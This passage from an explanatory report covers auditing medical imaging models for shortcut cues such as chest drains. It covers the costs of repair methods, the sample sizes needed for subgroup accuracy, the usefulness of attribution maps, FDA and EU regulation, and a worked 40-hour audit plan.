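An auditor who finds a shortcut will usually want the developer to repair the model, and tuning a repair can take much longer than running it once. Delzer and Bender worked with small training sets, so these figures are low compared with what a large collection would need:

| Repair method | One run | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | A few epochs, last layer only | Nothing beyond the usual training settings |
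| P-ClArC | At most 25 epochs, usually one to two minutes | Network layer, class, and how to compute the cue's direction |
| RR-ClArC | Sometimes over 200 epochs, each 10% to 100% slower than usual | The same choices, plus the form and strength of the penalty |
| Group DRO | Several hundred to over 1,000 epochs, never more than two hours | Mainly one setting, with five values tried |
| CFKD | The most computing of the five | Too expensive for a full search |

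The settings listed for P-ClArC include 13 positions in the network, two classes, two ways to compute the direction and three ways to summarise the activations, which makes 156 combinations. Trying them all would take roughly three to five hours, at one to two minutes each. The search for RR-ClArC is larger, because the penalty strength alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million.

For a dataset of 1,000 images, CFKD's teacher must judge up to 4,000 altered pictures. At ten seconds per picture, a person would need about 11 hours to judge 4,000, and pathology images would probably take longer.

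### What it costs to measure a group's accuracy

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a group is p, and an auditor tests it on n random images from that group. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

It is largest at p = 0.5. The last column below gives the number of random images the auditor would need, on average, if the group makes up 1% of the data:

| Images from the group | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Random images needed |
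|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 points | 200 |
| 10 | 16 points | 1,000 |
| 25 | 10 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | 5 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 40,000 |

With two images from the group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 points either way. Finding 100 takes 10,000 random images on average, but an auditor would need about 11,700 to be 95% sure of finding at least that many.

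Worst-group accuracy also tends to come out too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of two minority groups. If the auditor tests two images from each group, the lower of the two results averages 31%. With 100 images from each, it averages about 47%.

Detecting a severe failure takes far fewer images than measuring it precisely. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on most images, and the auditor flags it if it gets seven or fewer of ten minority-group images right. The auditor would flag a model that does equally well on the minority group about 1% of the time, and one whose accuracy there is 50% about 95% of the time. Ten images are therefore enough to catch a drop that large. Catching a drop from 95% to 85% with similar reliability takes roughly 130 minority-group images, which means drawing about 13,000 images at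 random if the group makes up 1% of the data.

All of this assumes that the auditor already knows which cue defines the group.

### How a map can save money without proving anything

Naming a suspected cue reduces the auditor's work because they can then search for examples with the same label but without the cue. If the cue is a copyright tag, the auditor can look for horse pictures from a source that doesn't add tags. If it is a chest drain, a hospital can search its radiology reports for patients with the same diagnosis but no drain. An attribution map can suggest which cue to test, even though it is weak evidence that the model relies on that cue.

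Suppose a person takes five seconds to read a map or label an image. Reading 300 maps takes 25 minutes. If a search for the suspected group is right half the time, the auditor has to check 200 candidates to get 100 useful images, which takes another 17 minutes. Labelling 10,000 random images takes about 14 hours. An auditor who tries the maps first, and labels random images only if the maps lead nowhere, saves time on average if

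25 + 17 < q × 833

where q is the chance that the maps suggest the right cue, and 833 is the 14 hours in minutes. The maps pay for themselves if q is above about 5%.

A wrong suggestion also takes only 17 minutes to check, after which the model's normal accuracy on the collected images shows that the suspected shortcut was probably harmless. False alarms make maps unreliable for deciding whether a model uses a shortcut, but they therefore do much less damage when an auditor uses the maps only to choose what to test next.

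The calculation favours maps in two ways. It assumes that the auditor can search for the suspected cue, which may not be possible for a faint texture or a patient's posture. It also leaves out any other shortcuts the random images might expose. An auditor can also find cues to test in hospital records or a list of errors, sometimes with less work than maps require.

### What studies test and what regulators ask for

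Many developers do none of this. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2025 scoping review, went through 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and chose 37 on detecting or correcting shortcuts for detailed analysis. They conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. (The 37 papers are not a testing rate, because the reviewers were looking for work on the subject.)

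Explanation methods are more common than checks on whether they work. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) cites a systematic review of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 (37%) used an explanation method, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt, but software that analyses medical images is not (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026). The most relevant guidance is the FDA's non-binding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In it, the FDA warns that models may rely on correlations in the data that don't correspond to a plausible biological mechanism, which is close to the definition of a shortcut.

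The draft recommends controlling bias by using representative data for development, testing and monitoring, and by evaluating performance across subgroups. It notes that performance may also differ between healthcare settings and input devices, among other factors. A manufacturer could address these points with external tests and accuracy figures for each group. The draft gives heatmaps as an example of a display that users can switch on or off, and recommends that manufacturers describe such displays.

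The final version is on the "B-list" of guidance that FDA plans to publish. In January 2026, the agency withdrew an older guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI, before and after they reach the market.

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Their makers will have to design them so that users can interpret the output, and supply instructions covering performance, limitations and human oversight. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Act's right to an explanation of certain automated decisions does not cover medical devices. A hospital that wants evidence about shortcuts before August 2028 should ask for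 it in the purchase contract.

### A worked audit on 40 hours

In this example, a developer has trained a detector for collapsed lungs on X-rays from two hospitals. The model misclassifies 180 of the 2,000 held-out images, and a third hospital is willing to share data. The budget is 40 hours of a radiologist's time. We assume the radiologist takes 30 seconds to look at an image or an attribution map and a minute to label an image.

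The order below is a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. "Stop" means the developer should repair the model before running more tests, since the repaired model will need a new audit anyway.

| Step | Hours | Reason for doing it at this point | Result that stops the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the model separately by hospital, scanner, department and other recorded fields | 3 | It uses labels and records that already exist | The model does much worse within each hospital than on the two combined |
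| 2. Cover the lungs and run the model again | 1 | It needs no named cue | The score barely falls |
| 3. Compare the 180 errors with 180 correct images of the same classes | 3 | The errors are already available | None, as this step only produces suspects |
| 4. Read 300 attribution maps from both classes | 2.5 | It may reveal cues that cause no errors in these data | None, as this step only produces suspects |
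| 5. Edit images to test three suspects, with controls | 4.5 | It can prove reliance without new data | The edit flips many more answers than the control |
| 6. Check 180 candidate images for each of two suspects that are hard to edit | 6 | A named cue makes the search affordable | Accuracy on the group is far below the rest |
| 7. Label 1,200 images from the third hospital and split the results by suspect | 20 | It can catch cues that nobody has named | A large fall overall or in one group |

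The developer should ask the third hospital for its images on the first day, because the request requires almost no radiologist time but may take weeks to fulfil. The labelling comes last because it uses half the budget.

The first step would have been enough to catch the problem in the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals, whose high score depended on mixing the hospitals' data. But this step can also mislead, because an auditor who checks 20 unrelated fields at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks suspicious by accident. The auditor should therefore add a small difference to the list of possible shortcuts and continue the audit. Software may eventually automate part of this step. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that searches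 a dataset for hidden biases that a model could learn.

Suppose the detector relies on chest drains, and nobody has recorded which patients have one. The first step finds nothing. The second is inconclusive because covering the lungs also hides much of the drain. The held-out set has 200 collapsed lungs, 160 with drains and 40 without. The model detects 90% of those with a drain and 35% of those without, so it misses 16 in the first group and 26 in the second.

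In the third step, the radiologist sees that 26 of the 42 missed cases have no drain, while most of the detected ones do. Labelling the remaining collapsed lungs for drains takes about three hours and confirms the 35% detection rate for cases without drains, with a standard error of 7.5 points on 40 images. The auditor then paints out the drain in some of the detected cases and, as a control, a strip of the same size elsewhere. If removing the drain changes far more of the model's answers than the control does, the audit stops after about 12 of the 40 hours, without attribution maps or external data.

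If every patient with a collapsed lung in the data had a drain and no other patient did, the third step would produce nothing. Attribution maps that repeatedly highlighted the drain could then be the first clue, and the edits in the fifth step could test it.

The evidence is strongest for steps 1, 5 and 7, which have each exposed problems in real medical models. Step 2 rests mainly on one study of chest X-rays and eye photographs, and step 3 rests mainly on one study in which students looked at everyday photographs.

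Step 4 has the weakest support. Nobody seems to have measured how often a radiologist who has studied the errors gets a new and correct suspect from the maps. The time allotted to this step and its place before the edits are both judgements. An auditor who already has strong suspects after step 3 could reasonably test those first and read maps only if the edits confirm none of them.

A hospital buying the detector should use a different order, beginning with step 7 and splitting the results by scanner, department and treatment. It often has no access to the training data, but its own X-rays are already an external test set. To test for markers that its own images lack, the hospital can ask the developer for a few training images, cut out anything that looks specific to their source, and paste it onto its own X-rays.
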